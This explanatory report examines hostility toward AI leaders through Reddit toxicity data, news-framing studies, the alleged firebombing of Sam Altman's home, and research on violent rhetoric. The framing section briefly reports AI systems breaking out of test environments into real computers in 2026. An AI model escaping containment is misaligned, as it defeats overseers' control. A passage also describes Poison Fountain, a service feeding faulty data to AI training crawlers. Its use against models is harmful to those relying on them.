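| General | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) | 3.0% |

Even in communities founded to oppose AI, about six posts in seven do not attack its supporters. In the pro-AI communities, nearly a quarter of posts insult opponents. This does not show that AI's supporters are ruder overall, because one community, r/DefendingAIArt, wrote 94% of the pro-AI posts. Its toxicity rate was 37.2%, compared with 9.8% in the other three pro-AI communities combined. When Zhang and colleagues treated each community as a single observation, they found no significant difference between the two camps.

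The 3.0% figure for attacks on AI systems and companies in general communities is probably too high. In a hand-labelled sample from those communities, the researchers judged 1.8% of posts toxic, while the detector flagged 3.1%. The sample contained only seven toxic posts, so the true rate is uncertain, but a correction would make the general communities look even less toxic.

Moderation may account for part of the contrast. Before the analysis, the team dropped posts that moderators had removed or users had deleted, and posts with little or no text. Posts marked as removed or deleted made up 26% of the original collection from the general communities but only 6% from the other communities. Much of that was presumably spam. But if moderators of the general communities also delete more abuse, members of those communities are slightly less polite than the remaining posts suggest. Zhang and colleagues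 acknowledge that they did not match the two groups for moderation, size or topic.

Toxicity in the conflict communities rose from 24.3% of posts in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and then levelled off, while monthly posts grew from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. When OpenAI released an image generator in March 2025 and users shared huge numbers of Studio Ghibli-style pictures, posts more than doubled but the toxicity rate barely changed. The data end before Coxon's warning, so they cannot show how it affected the tone.

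### What the Reddit figures leave out

The study does not measure how often people call AI executives psychopaths, madmen or enemies of humanity. Its codebook has six targets: AI systems, AI companies, pro-AI people, anti-AI people, platforms and other institutions, and "other". None is specific to named leaders, and no label records what the insult was. A post calling Sam Altman a psychopath could have been coded under companies, pro-AI people or "other". One calling Eliezer Yudkowsky a lunatic would probably have been coded under anti-AI people, a category that also includes insults to illustrators who oppose AI.

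Illustrators are relevant because much of this conflict is about images. The researchers looked for communities with search terms such as "AI art theft", "AI copyright" and "ban AI", and none of their terms mentioned extinction. Most of the "pro-AI people" under attack are therefore probably hobbyists who use image generators, not people who build them. One anti-AI community, r/AIDangers, is about the dangers of AI, but it supplied only 1,467 of the posts analysed. The researchers also considered r/ControlProblem, which discusses the risk of losing control of advanced AI, but excluded it because its scope was too narrow for a general community.

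Zhang and colleagues also excluded comments, images and links. This leaves out memes and, more importantly, the replies, where people on Reddit do much of their arguing. The comments could be more or less hostile than the posts, and we can't tell which from the study.

### Who writes the posts?

A few people can write many of the angry posts that readers tend to take as the view of a large group. In 2019 the Pew Research Center found that 10% of American adults on Twitter had written 97% of the tweets in its sample that mentioned national politics. Most users of such sites read but post little, so even a perfect count of posts would describe only the minority who post often.

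Posts in the Reddit data are less concentrated among a few users. Zhang and colleagues counted 175,246 users, 73% of whom posted once. The totals imply that this count covers the roughly 336,000 posts left after cleaning. If so, the one-time users wrote about 38% of those posts, and the 4% of users who posted six or more times wrote between 19% and 38%.

Toxic posting is more concentrated. Only 11.4% of people who started discussions wrote anything toxic in more than three and a half years. About half of those people posted only once, and they account for roughly 31% of the toxic posts. The other 69% came from about 10,000 people, or 6% of everyone who started a discussion. These figures are subject to the detector's errors and exclude people who only comment or read.

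Posting a lot doesn't make a person abusive. Among the 70 users with the most posts, around 100 or more each, 73% had written at least one toxic post. If everyone were equally likely to write one, even at the low rate of the general communities, about 99% of people with 100 posts would have done so. Because 27% of these heavy users never did, abuse seems to be a habit of some people and not just a by-product of posting often. Abuse is also a poor indicator of activism. Within the same community, people who posted about tools and tactics for resisting AI were less likely than other members to post anything toxic.

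A single person can dominate a small online community. The developer of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty text and code to the programs that gather training data for AI, created a community for it in February 2026 and by June had written 54% of its posts and 23% of its comments. If a journalist quoted five of those posts to show the mood of AI's opponents, three might be by the developer. The comments that people collected after the attack on Altman's home may also overrepresent a few people.

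## How do news media portray the people behind AI?

Most people have never met an AI scientist or executive, so their idea of one comes largely from the news. Journalists choose which parts of a subject to stress, and their choices affect who looks responsible. Researchers call this framing. *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing as choosing "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient. In Entman's account, a frame defines a problem, identifies its cause, judges whoever caused it, and may recommend a remedy.

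In the summer of 2026, AI systems broke out of test environments and got into real computers. Reporters could describe these events in three different ways, each of which could be accurate. If the story is that machines are slipping out of human control, readers would see the technology as the problem and blame its inventors, if anyone. If the story is that two companies tested their products carelessly, readers would blame the executives and might want inspections or fines. If the story is that testing exposed a fault early, readers would have hardly anyone to blame.

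### Old frames for new machines

Journalists told most of these stories about earlier technologies before they told them about AI. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) collect frames that earlier researchers found in coverage of nuclear power, biotechnology and other inventions. They do not list a culprit for each frame, so the last column gives the one the frame implies.

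| Frame | What the story is about | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Technology solves problems and improves lives | Nobody, or those who obstruct it |
| Pandora's box | Someone has released a danger that nobody can put back | Whoever opened the box |
| Runaway train | Technology is moving too fast to stop | Nobody in particular |
| Frankenstein's monster | A creation turns on people | Its creator |
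| Public accountability | Rules are missing or weak | Companies and governments |

So an article about AI can be alarming without being hostile to AI scientists. A reader who pictures a runaway train may be as frightened as one who pictures Frankenstein, but has less reason to think the scientist is wicked.

### How critical is the coverage?

Around 2010, the news mostly treated AI as a research topic or a science fiction theme. In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) traced how coverage changed across 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. They used software to group articles with similar vocabulary into 14 frames. Articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and the overall tone became more critical. Just over half of all the articles mentioned biased data, surveillance,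 cybercrime or disinformation.

The researchers did not include extinction among the risks they searched for. None of the 14 frames was about the people who make AI. The closest was business and finance, with 236 articles, and its ten most typical words included "chief" and "executive".

Zai and colleagues had eleven trained people read articles from eight newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The study period ended in November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the 1,588 articles with substantial content about AI, progress made up 35.5% of the frames, scientific and technical uncertainty 16%, and economic consequences 13.1%, while ethics was the rarest frame. Where a frame could be for or against AI, the favourable version was usually more common.

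The team's software analysis of the same newspapers also found progress to be the most common frame, but classed more of the progress and economic coverage as critical than as favourable. Zai and colleagues attribute this to the software handling context poorly. This is a good reason to be wary of claims about the tone of AI news that rest only on automated counting, including the finding that coverage became more critical in the 2010s.

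*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two newer language models, which probably interpret text better than older ones, to identify the moral, or lesson, of each of 8,924 English-language articles about AI. The articles came from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and dated from January 2022 to September 2024. North American stories were more likely than the others to have morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, and less likely to have morals about progress or cooperation. Greed and exploitation are faults of people, so some of this caution presumably concerns AI's makers and users, though the study did not separate these people from the technology.

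American and Canadian papers may not be especially hard on AI, however, because their journalists seem to write more negatively than those elsewhere about nearly everything. Piper and Pearman also examined 4,000 articles that came up in their search for "AI" but were mainly about something else. The models judged about 33% of North American AI articles negative, compared with no more than 15% in each of the other three regions, but they judged 41% of the other North American articles negative.

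Piper and Pearman also found that North American stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points when they adjusted for each article's tone. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with other news, because adjusting for tone may remove some of the concern about AI that the researchers wanted to measure. Articles about a danger usually have a negative tone because of that danger.

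### Stories without a culprit

Some ways of writing about AI leave out the people who make it. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) found that British news presented generative AI, which produces text and images, as human-like. Nguyen and Hekman warn that when journalists describe AI as if it were a person, it becomes easier to avoid asking who is responsible for it.

Presenting AI as inevitable can have a similar effect. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the New York Times, the Dutch paper de Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that all three treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, and compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of large technology companies. That is plausible, because nobody can be blamed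 for failing to prevent something inevitable. But it could also make readers resent executives who present their own decisions as inevitable.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports on 57 interviews with AI professionals, conducted in 2021 and 2023. Many of the interviewees also struggled to say who was responsible for AI's harms. They most often blamed the data. One, whom the researchers call Paul, insisted that the bad guy was "the person who gave the order". If insiders disagree this much, journalists have a lot of freedom in choosing whom to blame.

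Anthis and colleagues also compared 371,312 newspaper articles with about 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. Newspapers focused relatively more on the parts of AI systems, such as smart-home devices, while Twitter users focused more on social issues, such as European law. This difference doesn't suggest that newspapers were preoccupied with villains. But when software grouped the newspapers' words by how they were used, those closest to "openai" included "ousted" and "altman", which links the company's name to the board's firing of its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Twitter posts can't be used for comparison here because they end in April 2023, seven months before the firing.

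Coverage can also be grouped by its narrative about AI's future. *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* (Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) identifies four such narratives: warnings of existential risk, calls to develop AI faster, an emphasis on immediate harms such as deepfakes, and attempts to balance the risks.

The same people play different roles in each narrative. If AI threatens extinction, the companies are reckless and those who warn about it are public-spirited. In the accelerationist narrative, the companies are benefactors and the people issuing warnings stand in the way of cures. Someone who cares mainly about deepfakes may distrust the companies for causing the harm and the existential-risk thinkers for talking about something else. Gilardi and colleagues wrote an opinion article, so their four narratives are better read as a proposal than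 as a measurement of news coverage. According to the Hertie School's summary, they called for independent research into the interests behind each narrative.

### Who gets quoted?

News media give executives and company researchers a lot of space to speak for themselves. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry, and the rest came from government, universities, charities and elsewhere. Barakat also found that the Times called people from the industry "AI experts" but described a professor at Berkeley as an "outside expert".

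The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that 33% of the sources in an earlier analysis of British coverage came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. That analysis counted each source once, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Barakat's, but industry had a large share in both countries.

News coverage may affect whom people imagine when a pollster asks about AI scientists. Most of the researchers who answered the UCL survey did not work for companies, but a New York Times reader in early 2024 would mostly have come across people who did, and may have judged the whole profession by them.

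Some critics think that quoting executives so often amounts to free advertising. On the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, the technology writer Karl Bode complained that reporters repeat whatever a chief executive says, and blamed the rich owners of media companies. This criticism has some merit, especially when the claim is a forecast that no reporter can check. But the share of quotations from industry doesn't show how favourable an article is. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic counts as an industry source even when he warns about extinction, and a newspaper can quote an executive in order to contradict him.

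In the newspapers that Zai and colleagues studied, journalists supplied 62.6% of the frames in their own words, so counting quotations misses most of the framing. People from business supplied 13.4% of the frames and scientists 11.5%. Politicians and business people were the most euphoric about AI. Campaigners, ordinary citizens and experts from outside science were the most critical, but reporters seldom included their views.

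### Heroes and villains

News about individual AI leaders tends to cluster around dramatic events. The GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year* found that American cable channels mentioned OpenAI or Altman most when the board briefly forced him out. Business channels covered both more than general news channels did. A viewer who follows only big stories would therefore have seen Altman mainly as a man accused of misleading his board, or as one returning in triumph.

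Barakat found that the New York Times cast some of those involved in AI as benevolent protagonists and others as villains, contrasting Anthropic with OpenAI and the United States with China. Barakat gives no count of how often this happened. The contrast between the two companies is easy to tell as a story because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, but it can hide that both are racing to build the same technology.

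Journalists also cast one person in both roles. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, a review of two books, begins with Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods for humanity and suffered terribly for it. The comparison is flattering even though Prometheus was a thief. In *New Yorker Publishes 18-Month Sam Altman Investigation* (2026), the news digest Improve the News asked readers whether Altman was "a dangerous hype man" or "a visionary leader". The question left out the possibility that he is an ordinary executive with a poor record of candour.

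Some news coverage caricatures people who warn about AI as prophets of doom. Gizmodo called Jacob Coxon an "AI Doomlord" in a headline, which makes him sound like a comic-book villain even though he was trying to prevent a catastrophe. One headline does not establish a pattern, and no study appears to have counted how often the news presents such people as prophets, cranks or experts.

The most detailed study of how people portray an AI leader covers social media. *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy* (Stanusch and Rogers, 2026) draws on about 1,900 LinkedIn posts and 1,700 X posts collected after Altman's dismissal and return. On LinkedIn, the researchers found what they call "techno-hagiography", after the genre of saints' lives. Users described Altman as a lone genius, a returning hero and, in the researchers' paraphrase, a "Tech Hercules". On X, some users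 accused the men who run technology companies of having "God complexes".

People behave differently on LinkedIn and X, since they use LinkedIn to impress employers and have little to gain there from insulting a famous one. Stanusch and Rogers also gathered the X posts from staff of organisations working on AI and read only a small selection closely, so their study can't show whether admiration or hostility was more common. But the admirers and the critics both believed that a few exceptional men will decide the future of AI. An admirer who believes this would only have to change their mind about Altman's motives to see him as a villain.

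### Two headlines on the same day

On 18 September 2026, ten days after Coxon's warning, two news organisations published articles about different polls that could leave readers with very different impressions of how Americans view AI. Futurism's headline was "The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI". CBS News wrote that Americans "want to slow development but not stop it".

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), a Futurism article, reports on a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. About two thirds thought there was at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain that it could. These answers show how likely people think a disaster is, and none of the article's figures measures fear. Plenty of people who live near an active volcano would call an eruption fairly likely without being terrified. The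 headline's "terrified" may describe some of the 17%, but they are far from a majority.

The contrast between the Futurism and CBS headlines owes a lot to what each newsroom chose to stress. The CBS headline is about policy and is more restrained, although "Americans" means most Americans, as the title of the accompanying video makes clear. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) begins with the worse news that pessimism about AI outweighs optimism and that most people worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative. CBS could easily have made that the headline. Futurism could also have chosen a calmer headline, because only 48% in the Politico poll agreed that development should pause.

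Neither headline mentions the people behind AI, but in the Politico poll, 26% said that AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. Landymore takes this to mean that the public largely believes the leaders. That goes a little too far, since people who reject the marketing theory may be undecided or think the leaders are sincerely mistaken. Still, the result suggests that only a minority suspect a sales pitch.

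### Does coverage cause distrust?

Americans read fairly negative news and have little trust in AI executives, but this does not show that the news causes the distrust. Editors may be writing for readers who already dislike technology companies. An event such as Altman's dismissal can also both damage a person's reputation and produce bad headlines, so distrust and negative coverage would occur together even if the wording influenced nobody. The dates don't match either, because the large collections of articles all end by September 2024 and the polls with the lowest trust in AI executives are from 2026.

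Studying individuals is more informative than comparing national trends. In the Annenberg survey, people's media habits did very little to predict their opinions of AI scientists. This is evidence against a strong effect of news in general, but the survey did not record which articles people had read, so a few damning reports might still have strongly influenced those who saw them.

To measure how an article affects readers, researchers have to randomly assign who reads it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this with warnings of extinction, but they measured worry about AI, and people can become more worried about a technology without thinking worse of its makers. A warning from an AI scientist might even make that scientist seem more honest.

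People do not always believe the bad things they hear about AI. MIT News described an experiment in which researchers told participants something positive, neutral or negative about a chatbot's motives before they used it. Afterwards, 88% of those told something positive believed it, compared with 79% of those told something neutral and 44% of those told something negative. Perhaps a pleasant conversation with the chatbot contradicted what they had been told. Very few newspaper readers will ever talk to Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, so they cannot check what they read about either man in this way.

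The closest evidence about people is that the Amsterdam students considered a scientist at a university much more moral than one at a pharmaceutical company. Newspaper readers may likewise judge someone differently when an article introduces them as a professor rather than as an Anthropic researcher, but the study did not involve news articles or AI.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the framing of a news story changes what people think of AI scientists, executives or existential-risk thinkers. The New Yorker's investigation of Altman would suit one. Researchers could randomly assign two groups to read the same summary of it, one under Futurism's headline, which called him a sociopath, and the other under Semafor's, which said the investigation raised questions about his trustworthiness. A control group would read about something else. All three groups should then rate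 Altman, Amodei and AI scientists in general, to test whether a harsh headline about one executive damages the reputation of people it doesn't mention. The researchers should repeat the questions a month later to see whether any damage lasts.

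## Does hostile talk lead to threats and violence?

Most people who distrust AI executives, or even insult them online, will never threaten one. But a few people have attacked scientists and technologists, and such attacks began decades before ChatGPT. Researchers use the term "anti-technology extremism" to mean support for violence or sabotage against technology or the people who represent it.

### Machines and the people behind them

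Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. In June 1993 he badly injured the geneticist Charles Epstein and, two days later, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Kaczynski believed that modern technology forms a single system that nobody can reform, so he attacked people for their part in it. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) quotes the opening of Kaczynski's manifesto, which calls the Industrial Revolution and its consequences "a disaster for the human race".

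Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, divides anti-technology violence into attacks on infrastructure and attacks on individuals. People who attack infrastructure want to disable the system. Early in 2026 the group Vulkangruppe, which had sabotaged Tesla two years before, cut off power to thousands of people in Berlin. People who attack individuals choose them as representatives of technology, and the more famous the victim, the more attention the attackers get. Most earlier victims were little known. In 2011 a Mexican group injured two professors with a parcel bomb, and in 2012 Italian anarchists shot the chief executive of a nuclear engineering company in the leg.

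Some cases fit neither category neatly. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*). The attack targeted a person, apparently because of a grievance about a building. The Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* noted that the police had given no details of a suspect or motive.

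Lubrano describes a quiet rise in anti-technology extremism over the past fifteen years. The size of that rise is unknown because, as he points out, nobody has compiled a comprehensive global database of the attacks, and many of them are mislabeled. Records often list even Kaczynski as an environmentalist.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The federal case began with *Criminal Complaint*, an affidavit in which FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI chief Sam Altman's property in San Francisco early on 10 April 2026. It set fire to a gate. He then allegedly went to the company's headquarters, tried to break in, and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt. Villalobos refers only to "Victim-1" and "Company-1", but Fortune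 (2026) reported that Altman and OpenAI had confirmed they were the targets.

An affidavit like this only has to show probable cause, a much lower standard than the proof needed to convict at trial. It also gives only the investigators' side.

Police say Moreno-Gama was carrying a three-part document, which Villalobos attributes to him. The first part, "Your Last Warning", states that its author killed or tried to kill Altman, and lists names and apparent addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The author wrote that he was going to urge others to kill, so "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". The second part discusses "our impending extinction". The third is a letter telling Altman that if he survived, the author would take it as a divine sign that Altman should redeem himself.

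Other writings appeared under the accused man's name on the newsletter site Substack between January and March. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), whose headline treats his guilt as settled, quotes a post called "A Eulogy for Man". The post blames the race to build AI on "a few insecure men at the top" and praises a warrior who is willing to kill for his ideas. When reporters asked about the account in April, the FBI said it still had work to do on that material. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that he had also talked about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an exchange with podcast hosts, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

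If Moreno-Gama wrote all this, he believed that AI would destroy humanity and that a few bad men were to blame. Many peaceful people believe both, but the document attributed to him goes further, claiming that killing executives is justified and that others should join in.

Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm. The complaint contains no terrorism charge, but the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says prosecutors will treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

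OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that California prosecutors brought eight further charges, including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, and that the state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reported that the accused man denied attempted murder on 5 May. In June, Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that police were looking into whether someone had helped him, because an unidentified woman had phoned a hotel on his behalf. The call alone is slim evidence of a plot.

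The defense and prosecution disagree about the defendant's state of mind. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reported that his public defender, Diamond Ward, said he was a young man with a history of autism and mental illness who had been in an acute crisis. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that there was no evidence of mental health problems and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be".

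Jenkins's reply has looked weaker since a hearing on 8 July. The court heard that the accused man has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, in which treatment can replace prosecution, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Ward said he had been in acute psychosis, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The diagnosis doesn't settle what he intended that night. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to test whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. Neither the state nor the federal case had reached trial when the judge set that date.

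Two days after the fire, police arrested two people, aged 23 and 25, over gunfire near Altman's home. Quiroz-Gutierrez first says the home "was attacked twice in three days" but then concedes it is unclear whether the pair were targeting Altman. So the evidence reported that week supports one attack on Altman and one shooting nearby.

### Who cheered?

Altman published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker. Some people online were already celebrating the attack. Duffy found several X users who called it "justified" and one who called Moreno-Gama and Mangione "heroes". In the Fortune article *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, Roytburg (2026) reported that comments on Instagram and TikTok "generally run in one direction" and quoted four, including one that demanded the accused man's release because he "did nothing wrong". Older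 commentators mostly expressed regret and wished Altman well, a contrast Fortune called "a generational divide" in its headline.

The evidence for a divide is thin. Roytburg doesn't say how many comments she read, how she chose the four, or how old their writers were. She treats Instagram and TikTok as young people's platforms, although plenty of people over 40 use both. She also compares commenters with professional pundits. A columnist who cheered a firebombing would probably lose the column, so the contrast could be between people with a professional reputation to protect and people without one. Duffy doesn't give a count either, but she describes the posts as coming from "some corners of the internet".

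Many young Americans are angry about AI. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* reports a Gallup finding that the share of Generation Z (roughly, people born from 1997 to 2012) who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31%, while the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%. But being angry at a technology is very different from approving of an attack on a man's home, and more than half of Generation Z use AI regularly.

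Measuring how many people approved would require a careful poll of a representative sample. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has tracked a growing number of Americans who tolerate violence against officials or corporations, The Inquirer reports. But Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and colleagues showed in *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence* (2022) that vague questions and inattentive respondents had greatly inflated estimates of support for violence between political parties. The median of the earlier estimates was 18.5%, compared with 2.9% for their own, which came from better questions and attentive respondents. Even 2.9% of American adults would be several million people, nearly all of whom will never attack anyone.

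### Threats to staff and officials

In November 2025, OpenAI told people at its headquarters to shelter in place because callers had told police that a man was threatening to go to its offices and "murder people". In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) identifies him as a co-founder of Stop AI, a protest group that wants to end the development of advanced AI. He had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025. He was still missing in April 2026, so his own account is unknown.

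OpenAI has also long encouraged employees to take off their badges before leaving the office, according to Duffy. This protects engineers and office staff who aren't public figures. An attacker who can't reach a chief executive with bodyguards may choose someone easier to find. Lubrano warns that researchers are targets too because extremists see them as keeping the technological system going.

Counts of threats are hard to find. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton University group that tracks political violence, found at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Six is a minimum, since officials don't report every threat. But Roytburg cites a count of at least 142 activist groups in 24 states organising against data centres at the time, so the great majority of this opposition seems to be peaceful.

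The security firm Liferaft has reported a sevenfold rise in threats. Liferaft sells threat monitoring, so it gains when customers feel unsafe. The figure is also hard to interpret without the starting number and the firm's definition of a threat. A sevenfold rise could be from two threats to 14 or from 2,000 to 14,000. If the firm's software searches for hostile words, the total could grow simply because people were posting more about AI.

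### Whose words are to blame?

On 3 December 2025, according to Goldman, Moreno-Gama posted on an online forum that "it's time to actually act". This was four months before the New Yorker published its investigation of Altman, so the timing is evidence against Altman's initial suspicion that the newly published article was to blame.

That forum was a public Discord server run by PauseAI. Supporters of the industry soon blamed people who warn about extinction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that "doomers" should look seriously at what they had "helped incite". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises the AI safety movement, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young followers "even without explicit calls for violence".

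PauseAI condemned the attack and said that the accused was never one of its activists. It said he had joined its server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, and that a moderator had warned him about an ambiguous one. The group banned him after the attack. Stop AI said he had joined its forum months earlier and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" It said he stopped posting after he was firmly told that it would. Both groups have an interest in distancing themselves from him, but investigators can check their claims against the forums' records.

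If the accounts are accurate, neither group encouraged him to commit violence, and at least one turned him away when he raised the subject. But the accounts don't show how the groups' warnings affected him, which is Weiss-Blatt's point. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, denied that the safety community was to blame but accepted part of the argument. He told The Inquirer that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be a continuous effort.

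Even for someone certain that AI will kill everyone, violence makes sense only if attacking an executive would reduce the danger, and it almost certainly wouldn't. OpenAI would appoint another chief executive, its competitors would carry on, and politicians would find it easier to dismiss every warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose proposal to enforce an AI treaty with airstrikes alarmed many people, opposes violence by individuals partly because it would not work. Groups that warn of extinction could usefully explain this to their followers as often as they explain the risk.

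Others blame the companies. Replying to Krishnan, X users pointed out that AI executives have often predicted disaster themselves. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, agrees that industry leaders have been at the forefront of apocalyptic talk. She cites Altman telling senators that his "worst fears" were that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and Elon Musk calling AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. She argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk, and so become more willing to support or commit extreme acts.

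Abrams's own evidence suggests the effect is very small. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they believed they were living in the end times. That is around 100 million adults, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. Her comparison with Islamic State is also loose, because the group combined its prophecies with orders to kill, while PauseAI forbids violence.

Abrams's other example is the Zizians, the group that broke away from the rationalist community. She writes that its leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence to stop it. But the people whom members are accused of killing include a landlord, a border agent and one member's parents, none of whom built AI. The case shows that violent people can come from a community that worries about AI, but it is poor evidence that the victims were chosen because of that worry.

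The companies seem to have the weaker position in this quarrel. An executive who says that AI could end civilisation cannot easily complain when a campaigner says it too. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, at least criticised both extremes. Fortune (2026) quotes him mocking both people who expect everyone to live in beachside homes painting watercolours and "doomers" with a "dark view of humanity". His colleague Jason Wolfe publicly objected to lumping all critics together as doomers. Wolfe later said that reading Lehane's full remarks had changed his impression of them, because Lehane had acknowledged legitimate reasons to question AI.

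Abrams doesn't want companies to hide the dangers. She asks for warnings based on facts instead of fear, which is sensible but difficult when the alleged fact is frightening. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can avoid dramatic language and say what evidence would change the estimate, but is still telling people that everyone might die.

A third group points to money and work. IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026) reports that 56% of Americans earning under $50,000 a year fear AI will replace jobs their families depend on. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the mood resembles the upheaval of the late nineteenth century, when industrial work changed faster than institutions did and many workers resented factory owners. The sociologist Alex Hanna thinks most people angry at AI are ordinary consumers who feel cheated by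 its promises.

This explains the applause better than it explains the attack, though some commentators looked for a single cause of both. Villalobos describes a document about extinction and the people responsible for it, and mentions nothing in it about wages or electricity bills. Tomic himself thought the attacker was most likely "just a disturbed individual". But someone who has lost work to AI, or fears losing it, may have enjoyed seeing a famous executive frightened without having thought about extinction.

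### Why one case cannot settle it

To know whether apocalyptic warnings caused the attack, we would have to know what the man would have done without them. He might have done nothing or, if Ward is right that he was psychotic, attacked someone else for another reason. Illness and rhetoric could both have contributed, because a person in a crisis may take the subject of his fears from whatever he has been reading. In that case, the warnings could have influenced whom he attacked without being the reason he became violent.

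His presence on the PauseAI server is ambiguous for a similar reason. The discussions there may have made him more extreme, or he may have sought them out because he was already desperate. The order of events doesn't show which.

The rarity of such attacks doesn't show that the warnings are harmless either. Suppose that hearing about extinction turned one listener in 50 million violent. An audience of 100 million would then produce two attackers, but no experiment with a few thousand participants could detect the effect. With so few attacks, nobody could tell whether the warnings had caused them or whether one or two violent people happened to be interested in AI.

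### Experiments on violent language

Experiments can test whether violent language changes what people approve of. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), Nathan Kalmoe randomly assigned a representative sample of Americans to read political messages with or without mild metaphors of fighting and war. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people who already had aggressive personalities, especially young adults. This fits the idea that rhetoric matters mostly for a susceptible minority. But Kalmoe measured opinions rather than violent acts, and the messages were about politicians, not AI.

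Dehumanising language may contribute less to violence than people assume. Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017) tested its effects in *Dehumanization Increases Instrumental Violence, but Not Moral Violence*. Describing strangers in dehumanising terms made participants more willing to harm them for money, but not more willing to harm strangers who had behaved immorally. The researchers argue that people who want to punish someone need to see that person as fully human, able to deserve blame and to understand why they are suffering.

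The letter to Altman in the alleged document fits this second pattern, because telling him to redeem himself treats him as a person capable of moral choice. If the result applies to AI leaders, videos portraying Yuval Noah Harari as a reptile may be less dangerous than they look. The claim that an executive knowingly gambles with everyone's children may be more dangerous, because it gives a reason for punishment. The same may be true of Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder, which accuses the other side of killing people. But this is an inference from studies of strangers in invented situations.

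It also leads to an awkward conclusion, because some moral accusations are true. If people could not say that a company was endangering the public, society would have trouble stopping the company. Critics can reduce the risk by accusing people of specific acts, supporting the accusation with evidence and naming a lawful remedy, such as an inspection or a lawsuit.

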